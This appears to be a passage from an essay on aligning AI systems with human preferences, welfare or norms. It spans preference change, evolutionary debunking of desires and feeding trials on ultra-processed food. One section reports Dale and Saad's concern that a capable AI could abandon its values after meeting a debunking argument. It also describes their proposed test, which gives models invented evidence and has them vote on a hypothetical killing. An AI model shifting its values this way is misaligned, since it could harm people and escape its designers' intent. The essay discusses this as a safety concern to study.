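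Klingefjord's group tested a way to collect values by having a chatbot interview people about difficult cases, including how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with a verdict, such as telling her not to have one because of the Bible, but on reflection considered other things, including whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" to find the values that people thought wisest. Of a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. This is good evidence that people can accept such a procedure, but it doesn't show that a chatbot which follows the winning values leaves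 anyone better off. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

Their approach may also undervalue pleasure. They want models to separate values such as love and responsibility from "other signals", including tastes, fads and addictions. But many people would consider enjoying food part of a good life. A model that kept "vitality" and discarded "chocolate" would favour one side of the man's dilemma while appearing only to describe it. Their best safeguard is to let users inspect and contest the values a system attributes to them.

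### When systems help to form preferences

A system that serves people's preferences may also change them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour also creates new preferences. A recommender system could therefore change what people want by changing what they do.

Twins with identical tastes might start using different assistants, one that plans puddings and one that plans fruit. After a year, each twin might rate his own desserts 8 out of 10 and his brother's 4. Both assistants would have satisfied their users equally well, and each twin would choose his own again. The ratings can't show which twin had the better year, because each assistant helped form the taste by which its user judges it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude more generally that satisfaction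 alone can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want.

A defender of preferences could reply that people also have preferences about how their tastes change, which Franklin and colleagues call "preference-change preferences". The man might be glad to acquire a taste for bitter greens by learning to cook, but resent acquiring one from advertising he never noticed. On one account they cite, learning and deliberate self-improvement are acceptable causes of change, while subliminal influence and induced addiction are not, because they interfere with a person's autonomy. This reply widens the range of preferences that count, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of the twins, because each may now approve of how his taste developed, and the assistant may have influenced that approval too.

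Kanwal and Tran argue that systems should aim at well-being, which for them includes both flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences, within limits on how a system may change people. A system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, leave them regretting the result, shift their preferences too far, or worsen their factual errors. When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

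They state the limit on influence mathematically. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences a person would have with the system and those she would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The designer sets a budget *B* and a cap *δ*, and requires

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every time *t*.

Suppose the man's taste for sweet things would stay at 50 on a 100-point scale without the assistant, but rises to 52, 54 and 56 over three months with it. The distances of 2, 4 and 6 add up to 12, so a budget of 10 would rule the assistant out. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written, it limits only the distance. With a cap of 6, the assistant could move his taste from 50 to 56 in the first month.

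The choice of baseline matters even more. If advertising would have raised the man's taste for sweets to 60, an assistant that kept it at 50 would count as a strong influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction. They also discuss a more cautious rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only in ways that are at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have. They think that in practice a system following this rule would often do nothing. Anyone who wants a useful system has to decide which changes count as improvements, and Kanwal and Tran admit that they can't derive the answer from their mathematics.

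### Who defines welfare, and who measures it?

Gabriel may be right that most people accept a similar list of the things that make a life go well, but they can still disagree about how much each item matters. Suppose a pudding gives the man 3 units of enjoyment and reduces his health by 2 units. It leaves him 1 unit better off if the two count equally but 1 unit worse off if health counts double, so a designer who chooses the weights decides for him whether the pudding is worth eating.

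Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by having the assistant inform him and then follow his choice, as most defenders of choice would also want. But at nine in the evening he will usually choose the pudding. Anyone who thinks his health should come first will find the norms of a good assistant too weak, and will have to justify overriding him.

Measuring welfare is difficult too. Edelman and colleagues imagine AI agents that bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much the customers flourish by their own values. They leave open how to measure this so that suppliers can't manipulate the result. If a meal-planning company earned a bonus for every kilogram its users lost, it would have a reason to make its meals unappetising so that they ate less. Any measure of welfare is a proxy, and it can become unreliable when companies optimise for it, just as sweetness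 became an unreliable sign of nourishment.

Norms of conduct are easier to check, because an auditor can read the assistant's records and see whether it swapped the pudding or prompted the man at nine. But the assistant could obey every rule and still leave him no healthier or happier, so someone would have to study its users to find out whether the rules were any good.

### Whose norms?

If supermarkets dominate the negotiations, the norms for meal planners may permit paid promotion of puddings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many existing norms are oppressive and don't defend a norm merely because people follow it. They favour standards that developers can justify to each person affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They suggest giving extra weight to the people a system is most likely to harm, who also tend to know most about the harm. A rule that allowed the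 promotions would then have to be justified to people with diabetes.

When people can't reach an agreement, or don't have time to seek one, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let systems follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This avoids a lot of negotiation, but it gives power to whoever works out what people would have agreed to.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) makes a different objection, that even a fair procedure may endorse bad values if the negotiators hold them. The paper proposes minimum standards that no negotiation can remove, and accepts that these will rule out many preferences people actually have. Such standards would protect a minority from a hostile majority, but whoever sets them would hold a power that the negotiators could not take back.

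Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond to doubts about agreement partly by arguing that people are even less likely to agree on how much each person's preferences should count. Someone would have to decide this for any system that adds up everyone's preferences. The researchers accept that fair agreement will take more than better software, and they call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems. Without such a body, the company that sells the meal planner will write most of the norms the planner follows.

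## Does a desire's evolutionary origin count against it?

People crave sugar because sugar helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. They love their children for the same kind of reason, and friendship probably spread because people with allies did better than people without. Hardly anyone thinks that parents should trust their love less once they learn this. So the fact that a desire evolved for other conditions is not enough to show that it is a poor guide.

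### Causes and reasons

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. A medical theory holds that the disease explains his views on alienation. Even if it does, refuting those views requires finding fault with the reasons Marx gave for them.

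Some origins do count against a belief. Someone who formed a belief by tossing a coin should give it up when they remember doing so, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the belief was true. Kahane calls such a process "off track". In his account, a debunking argument has two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process is off track. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified.

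The causal premise is hard to establish, because it requires showing that an off-track process explains the belief without the involvement of anything that responds to the truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity.

Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who discovers that she was given the pill loses her reason for the belief, but she hasn't learned anything about trees. (One species of baobab does in fact grow wild there.)

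An argument of this kind can undermine the belief that a craving is worth satisfying, but not the craving itself, which can't be true or false. A designer relies on that belief whenever he treats a purchase as evidence of benefit. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, held that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is neutral about whether the attitude is justified, except that it defeats the argument that an attitude must be justified because everyone has it. Everyone would have it whether or not it was justified. Similarly, if a company's hundred million users all like the same thing, a shared inheritance could produce that agreement whether or not the thing was good for any of them.

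Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little. Many judgements of value rest only on an intuition, so if evolution explains the intuition away, they may have no support left.

### Two ways to repair the argument

One way to repair the argument that a desire's evolutionary origin counts against it is to appeal to reliability. A desire can become a poor guide when the environment changes. Sweetness was a good proxy for nourishment in the ancestral environment, but it is a bad one in a shop full of candy.

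On the debunking version of the argument, desires were never a guide to what is worthwhile, even in the environment where they evolved. Selection favoured desires that led to more descendants, and people's own good mattered only where it affected that number. So on this view, a desire's fit with its environment, old or new, is no reason to believe that satisfying it is worthwhile.

The difference is easier to see with some probabilities. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a certain thing would be good or bad for a woman, and then learns that she wants it. Let

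*r* = P(she wants it, if it is good for her) / P(she wants it, if it is bad for her).

The observer should put the chance that what she wants is good for her at *r*/(1 + *r*). A defender of the reliability version might say that *r* was 3 for food in the ancestral environment, which gives 75 per cent, and is one third for candy today, which gives 25 per cent. Her wanting the candy would then be evidence that it isn't good for her. On a strict reading of the debunking version, *r* is always 1, so the chance stays at 50 per cent.

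So the debunking version can show that desires are uninformative about what is good for people, but not that they mislead. A system that followed uninformative desires would serve people no better than chance, which is a good reason to optimise for something else. But the case against satisfying desires depends on the stronger claim that people often choose what leaves them worse off, and only the reliability version supports that claim.

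The two versions also give different verdicts on particular desires. In the table, the reliability version takes reproductive success as its standard.

| Desire | Reliability version | Debunking version | Usual effect on people's lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet food, in a shop that sells candy | Counts against it | No support either way | Often bad |
| Sex, with contraception | Counts against it | No support either way | Often good |
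| Revenge on a cheat | Perhaps no complaint | No support either way | Often bad |
| Care for one's children | No complaint | No support either way | Often good |

By this standard, the desire for sex misfires when couples use contraception, even though many of them are better off for using it. The debunking version avoids this mistake because it never counts serving reproduction in a desire's favour, so failing to serve it can't count against the desire.

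Revenge may still do what it evolved to do. In an office where everyone hears about everything, a reputation for hitting back probably deters cheats, as it would have in a small band. But the man who earns that reputation may also spend ten years on a feud that makes him miserable. Someone might defend his anger as the wisdom of a thousand generations. The debunking version of the argument undermines that defence, but the reliability version does not if reliability is judged by reproduction.

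*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on an internet forum, applies something like the reliability version to AI. It proposes that AI systems learn what humans value from evolutionary psychology, which could also provide a "theory of errors" for conditions unlike those in which humans evolved. The post calls eating too much sugar and dying of diabetes maladaptive and therefore "clearly a bad idea". But if maladaptive means bad for reproduction, the same reasoning would make contraception a bad idea.

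The obvious remedy is to judge desires by welfare instead. The reliability version then requires that following a given desire used to do people good and that it now does so less often. Both claims are plausible for sweetness. The first is doubtful for revenge, since an ancestor who terrified his neighbours may have left many children but lived badly. If so, the desire for revenge has always been a poor guide to welfare, and a change of environment isn't needed to explain why.

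### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street gave one of the best-known versions of the debunking argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), though she was arguing against realism about value and not against desire as such. Realism here is the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have on reflection. She counts desires among these attitudes, along with approval, disapproval and judgements about what one ought to do.

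Her first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have reason to punish or shun someone who deliberately harmed them. A creature with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection shaped such judgements indirectly. It produced cruder tendencies, some of which humans share with chimpanzees, and these influenced the judgements people now make. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they should kill other men's offspring, and women might not hold it against them. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

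A realist then has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value.

Street argues that if the evolutionary forces that shaped our values have no relation to which values are true, then most of our values are probably mistaken. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck.

The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was truly valuable. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is bad science. An animal that notices a predator can avoid being eaten, but it is much less clear how noticing an independent truth about value would help it to breed. A simpler explanation is that parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and more of those children survived. The feeling would then work rather like the reflex that pulls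 a hand off a hot surface. This simpler explanation also accounts for people's tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. The tracking account could explain that tendency as recognition of a truth about value only if outsiders really mattered less.

Street concludes that realism is false. She holds that things are valuable because creatures value them, and that a person's values are mistaken when they would not survive scrutiny in light of the facts and their other values.

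This makes her argument hard to use for dismissing evolved desires. On her view, evaluative truth depends on people's attitudes, however they came to have them. Railton's account of a person's good escapes the dilemma because it depends on what that person would want if fully informed. In his example, a fully informed Lonnie would want his thirsty self to drink clear fluids. The dilemma does apply to a designer who says that health and education are good for people regardless of what they would care about on reflection. The debunking argument is therefore a bigger problem for some alternatives to preference than for considered preferences.

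Physical pain looks like an exception, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street points to patients who report, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. If a sensation counts as pain only when the sufferer minds it, the badness of pain depends partly on an attitude. If a sensation can be pain without the sufferer minding it, the realist has to explain why people dislike such sensations, and evolution explains that without assuming that they are bad in themselves.

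Realists have replied to both points about selection and truth. Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* and argues that the three main objections to it fail. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) questions whether science alone can explain what people value. If there are good reasons in ethics, and recognising them helped to form our beliefs, an explanation that mentions only evolution and culture is incomplete, like an explanation of a competent mathematician's beliefs that doesn't mention her understanding of the mathematics.

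That reply shows that the debunker can't assume good reasons played no part. But it depends on an assumption that Street would not accept, so it doesn't show that good reasons did play a part.

### What else an AI system could follow

Dale and Saad apply these arguments to the alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that capable AI systems act on an appropriate set of values. Many technical proposals take human preferences as that set. Dale and Saad point out that some humans are sadists, and that, given humanity's moral record, a system aligned with its preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They survey four kinds of target, which can overlap:

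- *Psychological targets* are states of mind, such as people's actual preferences, or the preferences they would have with full information.
- *Procedural targets* are whatever a procedure selects, such as a referendum or a vote by elected delegates.
- *Direct normative targets* state a value outright, such as benefiting all sentient beings or acting in ways nobody could reasonably reject.
- *Indirect normative targets* point to values without stating them, such as whatever the true moral theory endorses.

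Preferences have a practical advantage over moral ideas, which are much harder to formalise. Social scientists know how to measure preferences, and engineers know how to represent them. Dale and Saad also allow that the right target may depend on a system's power. A personal assistant that affects only its owner may be right to follow the owner's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future should not depend on one person's whims.

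The evolutionary origin of values matters whichever target a designer chooses. People may want their values corrected in light of the best evidence, including evidence about evolution, and a system that served their preferences would then have to consider that evidence. A vote might need to exclude preferences that rest entirely on a debunked hostility to outsiders. A designer who specifies moral values directly has to ask which of them survive debunking. The indirect approach of aiming at "the true moral theory" seems safest because it leaves the answer open, but choosing that standard is itself a value judgement, and a sufficiently sweeping debunking argument would also apply to it.

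Dale and Saad examine the most sweeping argument, that our values are deeply and irremediably mistaken because they are a product of evolution that doesn't track moral truth. If that were right, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about what to align a system with. They think such global arguments are probably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of one's beliefs. They give more weight to "local" arguments against particular values, such as retribution or favouring one's own species. Even an unsound argument could matter in practice, because a capable AI might come across it and change its values.

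For that reason, Dale and Saad would rather an AI changed its values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much. Responding badly could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding well would not make an otherwise dangerous system safe. As a safeguard, they propose a "parliament" of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when its members largely agreed. They suggest testing one by giving three models invented evidence that the human belief that early death is bad has a suspect origin, then asking them to vote on killing a hypothetical person for a small increase in their budget. One vote against would stop it. They report no results from this test, so it is unknown how well such a parliament would work.

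### What would be left to serve?

Suppose a designer uses the debunking version to dismiss a woman's urge to keep scrolling past midnight, and wants to serve her wish to sleep instead. That wish evolved too, since rested people did better than exhausted ones, so the same argument applies to it. Her wish for health also evolved, and her dislike of being the only one at work who hasn't heard the news probably did too. When she reflects on a free morning, she is largely weighing such wants against one another. Even the designer's concern for her has a similar history if moral feeling evolved to foster cooperation, as the philosopher Richard Joyce argues.

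Street considers the reply that people can correct for evolution's influence on their values by reflecting on them. She answers that people can assess a value only by relying on other values they hold. If evolution has distorted most of these, reflection is like sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

Kahane raises this problem for philosophers who debunk selectively. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, for example, use evolution to discredit the intuition that it is worse to push a man in front of a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills him. They suggest that natural selection gave people a horror of violence at close range but no similar response to killing at a distance. But the premise that evolution doesn't track truths about value applies equally to values that Greene and Singer might want to keep. Kahane concludes that if such arguments work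 at all, they lead to a radical revision of what we value.

A designer might try to stop this slide by arguing that selection favoured survival, and survival is usually good for people. Desires that kept our ancestors alive would then be for good things more often than not, even though selection never aimed at anyone's good, and *r* would be above 1. A determined debunker will reply that people believe survival is good only because they evolved to believe it. But a debunker who dismisses that belief can't then cite diabetes as evidence against candy, because that evidence relies on the same belief.

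### Can anyone debunk selectively?

Street's own solution is for people to test whether their values cohere with one another and with the facts. Many people reject the idea that outsiders matter less, because it conflicts with their other beliefs about how to treat people. They could do this without knowing that the idea evolved. A craving for candy may fail the same test if it conflicts with a wish to live long enough to know one's grandchildren. The test works well if value depends on what people care about. But for a realist who admits that most of our starting values are mistaken, making them consistent brings them no closer to the truth. A harmful desire could also pass the test, since a man who prizes honour above comfort could plan a revenge that fits everything he values.

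Another test is whether someone still endorses a desire after learning where it came from. Parents who read about evolution seldom decide to love their children less. A driver who learns that his rage at being cut off evolved among people who would meet again may find it easier to let go, since he will never see the other driver again. Learning a desire's origin can therefore change whether a person endorses it. Dale and Saad make a similar point about someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop the belief once she knew all the facts, including how it evolved, then evidence for those facts counts against the belief, even on the view that her own attitudes set the standard.

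Parfit's point limits what this test can prove, because parents would approve of parental love whether or not it was justified. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that it is justified independently of what they think. But if a person's good consists in what she would want on reflection, her approval partly determines what is good for her and doesn't have to be evidence of anything else.

Selective debunking is more difficult, because it needs a way to distinguish the rejected desires from the rest, and all of them evolved. Dale and Saad warn that an AI trained to reject favouritism towards humans because it stems from tribalism might go on to reject the importance of friends and family. The reliability version does provide a distinction, because a designer can ask whether changed conditions have made a particular desire less good for people than it was. The same test applies to reflection.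 In the comments on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, the post's author suggests that the willingness to reflect on values and change them is itself an evolved adaptation, which comes into play mainly when people realise that their older values have become maladaptive. On the reliability version, that origin does not count against reflection.

This version of the argument needs a view about what is good for people, because without one we can't say that a desire is a poor guide to it. It also needs separate evidence for each desire. For appetite, that means feeding people different diets and measuring how much they eat.

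## What feeding trials show about evolved appetite

A feeding trial can show that people eat more on one diet than on another. Attributing the extra eating to evolutionary mismatch requires other evidence too, because people could overeat for reasons unrelated to their ancestors.

### Three criteria for a mismatch

Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set three criteria for such claims:

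- The condition is more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one.
- Some difference between the two environments helps to cause it.
- A mechanism in the body explains how that difference produces the condition.

Researchers cannot study ancestral people directly, so they compare industrial societies with groups that live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. Lea and colleagues warn that these groups are not ancestral populations, although they eat little processed food and are very active.

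Lea and colleagues' worked example is heart disease, which is rare in these groups. Their members get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial societies, and exercise protects the arteries. Overeating is a harder case. Lea and colleagues list obesity among the conditions that used to be rare and are now common, but a population that sits more can gain weight without eating more. Testing whether modern food makes people eat more requires changing the food and keeping everything else the same, which feeding trials try to do.

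The mechanism is the hardest part to establish. At the genetic level, Lea and colleagues look for variants that selection favoured in the past but that now harm their carriers, and they report only a handful of clear cases. Variants of the gene *APOL1*, for example, protect against a parasite common in Africa but raise the risk of kidney disease in African Americans. One candidate for obesity is a variant of *CREBRF* found in Samoans, which shows signs of past selection. It is associated with a 1.3-fold higher risk of obesity but a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In laboratory cells, the variant reduced energy use and increased fat storage. These findings concern what the body does with food and give no evidence about how much people want to eat.

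The shortage of genetic cases is weaker evidence against mismatch than it may seem. Geneticists find such variants by comparing people who carry them with people who don't. If selection gave everyone much the same liking for sweetness or sense of fullness, there would be little difference for them to detect.

### Humans kept evolving

In *Paleofantasy* (2013), the evolutionary biologist Marlene Zuk argues that human bodies have changed since the Stone Age and never fitted their surroundings perfectly. Many adults can digest milk, for instance, because their ancestors kept dairy animals and selection favoured those who could drink the milk. Zuk objects to a popular version of the mismatch story, used to support Stone Age diets, that tends to assume the opposite on both points.

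Lea and colleagues date both the European version of this change and a West African adaptation to malaria to the last 10,000 years. But they see rapid adaptation as a source of future mismatches, because a trait that suits local conditions may do harm when those conditions change.

Zuk's objection is a good reason to distrust claims that humans never adapted to farmed food. It has much less force against claims about foods that became common within living memory, because fifty years is only two generations, compared with about 400 in ten thousand years. Kevin Hall, a former researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, told Bonnie Liebman of *Nutrition Action* that genes account for 40 to 70 per cent of the variation in body size among people in a given environment, but that they changed too little in half a century to explain the rise in obesity.

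### Twenty people on a hospital ward

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested the effect of modern food directly. They used NOVA, a Brazilian classification that sorts foods by how manufacturers process them rather than by their nutrients. "Ultra-processed" foods, such as soft drinks and most packaged snacks, are made industrially with additives that home cooks rarely use.

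Ten men and ten women, with an average age of 31 and stable weights, lived on a hospital ward for 28 days. Each ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed diet for two weeks, in random order. The researchers offered them three meals a day and constant snacks, about twice the calories they needed in all, and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The meals compared as follows:

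| Meals as served | Ultra-processed | Unprocessed |
|---|---|---|
| Calories per day | 3,905 | 3,871 |
| Share of calories from protein | 16.1% | 18.7% |
| Sugar, grams per 1,000 kcal | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| Fibre, grams per 1,000 kcal | 21.3 | 20.7 |
| Energy density with drinks, kcal per gram | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Energy density without drinks, kcal per gram | 1.96 | 1.06 |

The participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They ate more carbohydrate and fat but almost the same amount of protein. On average they gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. Some of the change was probably water, because they also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet, but body fat rose by 0.4 kg on that diet and fell by 0.3 kg on the unprocessed one.

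The gap narrowed a little with time. Daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, but in the second week it was still 459 kcal higher than on the unprocessed diet. The gap may also have depended on the menu. Once a week each person spent a day in a sealed chamber that measured energy use, and ate meals that the researchers didn't serve on other days. On those days intake was nearly identical, at 2,651 kcal on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 on the unprocessed one.

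The participants also rated their meals on 100-point scales. Pleasantness ratings differed by only 4.8 points between the diets and familiarity ratings by 2.7, and either difference could be due to chance. Reported hunger, fullness and satisfaction also didn't differ detectably between the diets after the researchers adjusted for how much people ate. But people ate about 17 kcal a minute faster on the ultra-processed diet.

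### Eating more without liking it more

Hall and colleagues mention a theory that manufacturers give ultra-processed foods "supernormal appetitive properties". Their results count against the simplest version of that theory, in which people overeat such food because it tastes better than anything in nature. Participants ate no more sugar on the ultra-processed diet than on the other, so sweetness, the standard example of an exaggerated cue, can't easily explain the extra calories. Participants also didn't report enjoying the ultra-processed food more.

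The pleasantness result is not very secure because, with only twenty participants, the real difference could be about ten points rather than 4.8. A supernormal stimulus also doesn't have to give more pleasure, since wanting can rise without liking. That could explain the result, but the trial gives no direct evidence for it. Participants didn't report feeling hungrier or more able to eat, and the published ratings don't measure how hard they would have worked for another helping.

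Hall's participants also never chose between the two diets, unlike the gulls in the egg experiments, which could choose between a real egg and a giant one. The trial therefore measured how much participants ate of whichever diet the researchers served, not which diet they would have preferred.

The ratings fit better with an explanation based on what makes people stop eating. Suppose people feel full partly because of a meal's bulk or the time it takes to chew. If most wild foods were bulky, fullness would have been a fair guide to calorie intake in the ancestral environment. Someone eating a food with twice as many calories per gram would take in more calories before feeling full, even if the food tasted no better. That would still be a mismatch, because fullness would no longer track calorie intake as well, but the food would not have to be unusually tempting.

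A designer who relied on these people's ratings of how pleasant each meal was and how full they felt afterwards would have had no warning that they were gaining weight on one of the diets.

### Calories per gram

The researchers had matched the meals' energy density only with drinks included. They dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals, but drinks do little to fill people up. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals had about 85 per cent more calories per gram than the unprocessed ones.

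Hall then designed a larger trial, registered as NCT05290064, to separate the effects of energy density from those of hyperpalatability. Nutritionists call a food hyperpalatable if it is high in fat and sugar, fat and salt, or carbohydrate and salt. Participants ate each of four diets for a week. Slides from a talk, *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024), give unpublished results for the first 18 of a planned 36 participants.

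| Diet | Kcal per gram, without drinks | Calories from hyperpalatable foods | Extra kcal a day over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | |
| Ultra-processed, low density | 1.01 | 55% | about 170 |
| Ultra-processed, high density | 1.90 | 56% | about 630 |
| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyperpalatable | 1.95 | 74% | about 200 |

The last column is a reconstruction, because the text of the slides gives four differences, of 1,000, 200, 630 and 170 kcal, without saying which diets each one compares. The three smaller differences are probably the steps between neighbouring diets, because they add up to exactly 1,000, the gap between the minimally processed diet and the most extreme one. This fits Hall's remarks to Liebman that people did not overeat on the low-density ultra-processed diet, but still did on the high-density one with fewer hyperpalatable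 foods. *Ultra-processed foods and calories* (Nestle, 2024) instead takes 630 to be the gap between the two ultra-processed diets at the extremes.

On these figures, energy density accounted for most of the difference in calories eaten. The steps of 170 and 200 kcal could each be due to chance, but the step of 630 kcal almost certainly isn't. As in the 2019 trial, people reported no significant differences in appetite or in how pleasant the meals were.

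The trial was a much weaker test of hyperpalatability than of energy density, so it does not show that hyperpalatability hardly matters. It doubled energy density but raised the share of calories from hyperpalatable foods only from 56 to 74 per cent, and even the minimally processed diet got more than half its calories from such foods. The results are also provisional, because the trial was still under way when Hall spoke to Liebman. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, did not include it among the four published trials he reviewed in June 2026.

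Texture also affects how much people eat. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one of foods that people eat quickly and the other of foods that take longer. People ate 369 kcal a day more on the faster diet, according to Infobae's *Por qué algunos alimentos ultraprocesados pueden ser más perjudiciales que otros* (2026). A Japanese trial with only nine participants found a larger gap than Hall's between ultra-processed and other food, 813 kcal a day, which its investigators attributed to less chewing. In Hall's later trial, people ate at about the same speed on all four diets, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

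Protein is another possible explanation, because participants in the 2019 trial ate the same amount of it on both diets. If people keep eating until they get enough protein, they will eat more of a diet that contains less. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most about half of the 508 kcal. *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance* reports a test in which 21 young adults ate two equally palatable ultra-processed diets for 54 hours each. Raising protein from 13 to 30 per cent of calories reduced intake by an average of 196 kcal a day, but people still ate more than they burned.

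### Is processing to blame?

Critics object that these trials changed too many things at once to show that processing causes overeating. Louie points out that Hall's two diets used quite different dishes, such as ravioli on one and baked cod on the other. *Exposure to processing from ultraprocessed diets and in feeding studies* calls energy density a "total confounder" in three feeding trials, meaning that it could explain the results instead of processing.

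A government that wants to tax or label foods by how processed they are should take this objection seriously, because a dense home-made food may make people overeat much more than a low-density ultra-processed one. But the objection does less damage to the argument about evolved appetite, which doesn't depend on processing itself being the cause. If appetite responds to bulk and chewing, we should expect people to overeat foods that are energy-dense and soft, and manufacturers happen to produce a lot of food that is both.

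Ultra-processed food may have some effects even when its nutrients match those of whole food. *Even when calories and nutrients match* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal that matched it on a dozen nutritional measures. A larger rise in insulin does not by itself show that people eat more.

*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) describes the trial with the most closely matched diets so far. Researchers at Virginia Tech fed 27 people aged 18 to 25 two diets for two weeks each. One diet got 81 per cent of its calories from ultra-processed food and the other none, but the two matched on 22 characteristics, including energy density. This time the researchers fixed the calories to keep weights steady, then let people eat freely at a breakfast buffet after each diet.

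SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat* reports that, overall, people ate no more at the buffet after the ultra-processed diet than after the other diet. Among the participants, who were aged 18 to 25, only those 21 or younger ate more. That may be a real sign of vulnerability in adolescence, but a subgroup difference in a small trial with no overall effect needs to be tested in another trial before it justifies talk of rewiring. The trial also can't show how much of the ultra-processed diet itself people would have eaten, because the buffet measured how a diet affects later eating.

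### Two healthy diets at home

A 2025 trial in *Nature Medicine*, led by researchers at University College London, came closer to ordinary life than trials on a ward, where people don't shop, cook or pay for food. It delivered minimally processed and ultra-processed meals to 55 adults at home, for eight weeks on each diet. Both diets followed British guidelines for healthy eating, and people could eat as much as they liked. SciTechDaily's *Eat More, Weigh Less* (2025) reports that they lost 2.06 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. The researchers estimated that people ate 290 kcal a day less than they needed on the minimally processed diet and 120 kcal less on the ultra-processed one.

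The difference of 170 kcal a day is about a third of what Hall found in 2019. Louie objects to calling the smaller weight loss "excess consumption", and he is right, since people who are losing weight are not overeating. He also points out that 18 per cent withdrew while eating the minimally processed diet and none while eating the ultra-processed one, even though all the food was free and delivered to the door.

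A meal company that judged its menus by how many customers stayed would therefore have picked the diet on which people lost less weight. That may not be a mistake, since a ready-made lasagna saves time and some people may reasonably prefer an easier evening to losing another pound. The dropouts show that people found one diet easier to keep to, but not whether they would stand by that preference on reflection.

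### Do people choose well from whole foods?

The evidence so far suggests that modern food easily misleads our appetite. In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom and his co-authors (2026) ask instead why Hall's participants ate so little on the unprocessed diet. They went back to the 2019 data and looked at which parts of each meal people ate.

Brunstrom and his co-authors found that people on the unprocessed diet filled up on fruit and vegetables and ate less of the richer foods. Fox News' *People lost weight while eating significantly more food* lists pasta, steak and cream among the foods they left unfinished. The average unprocessed meal was 57 per cent heavier than the average ultra-processed one but had fewer calories, 719 against 830. The researchers take this as evidence of "nutritional intelligence", meaning that people given whole foods balance calories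 against vitamins and minerals without having to think about it.

People with a constant supply of free steak and cream ate a lot of vegetables and lost weight. This is a serious problem for the view that evolved appetite amounts to "eat the richest food in sight". It also conflicts with the idea that the body is built to store fat whenever food is plentiful, which predicts that they would have gained fat.

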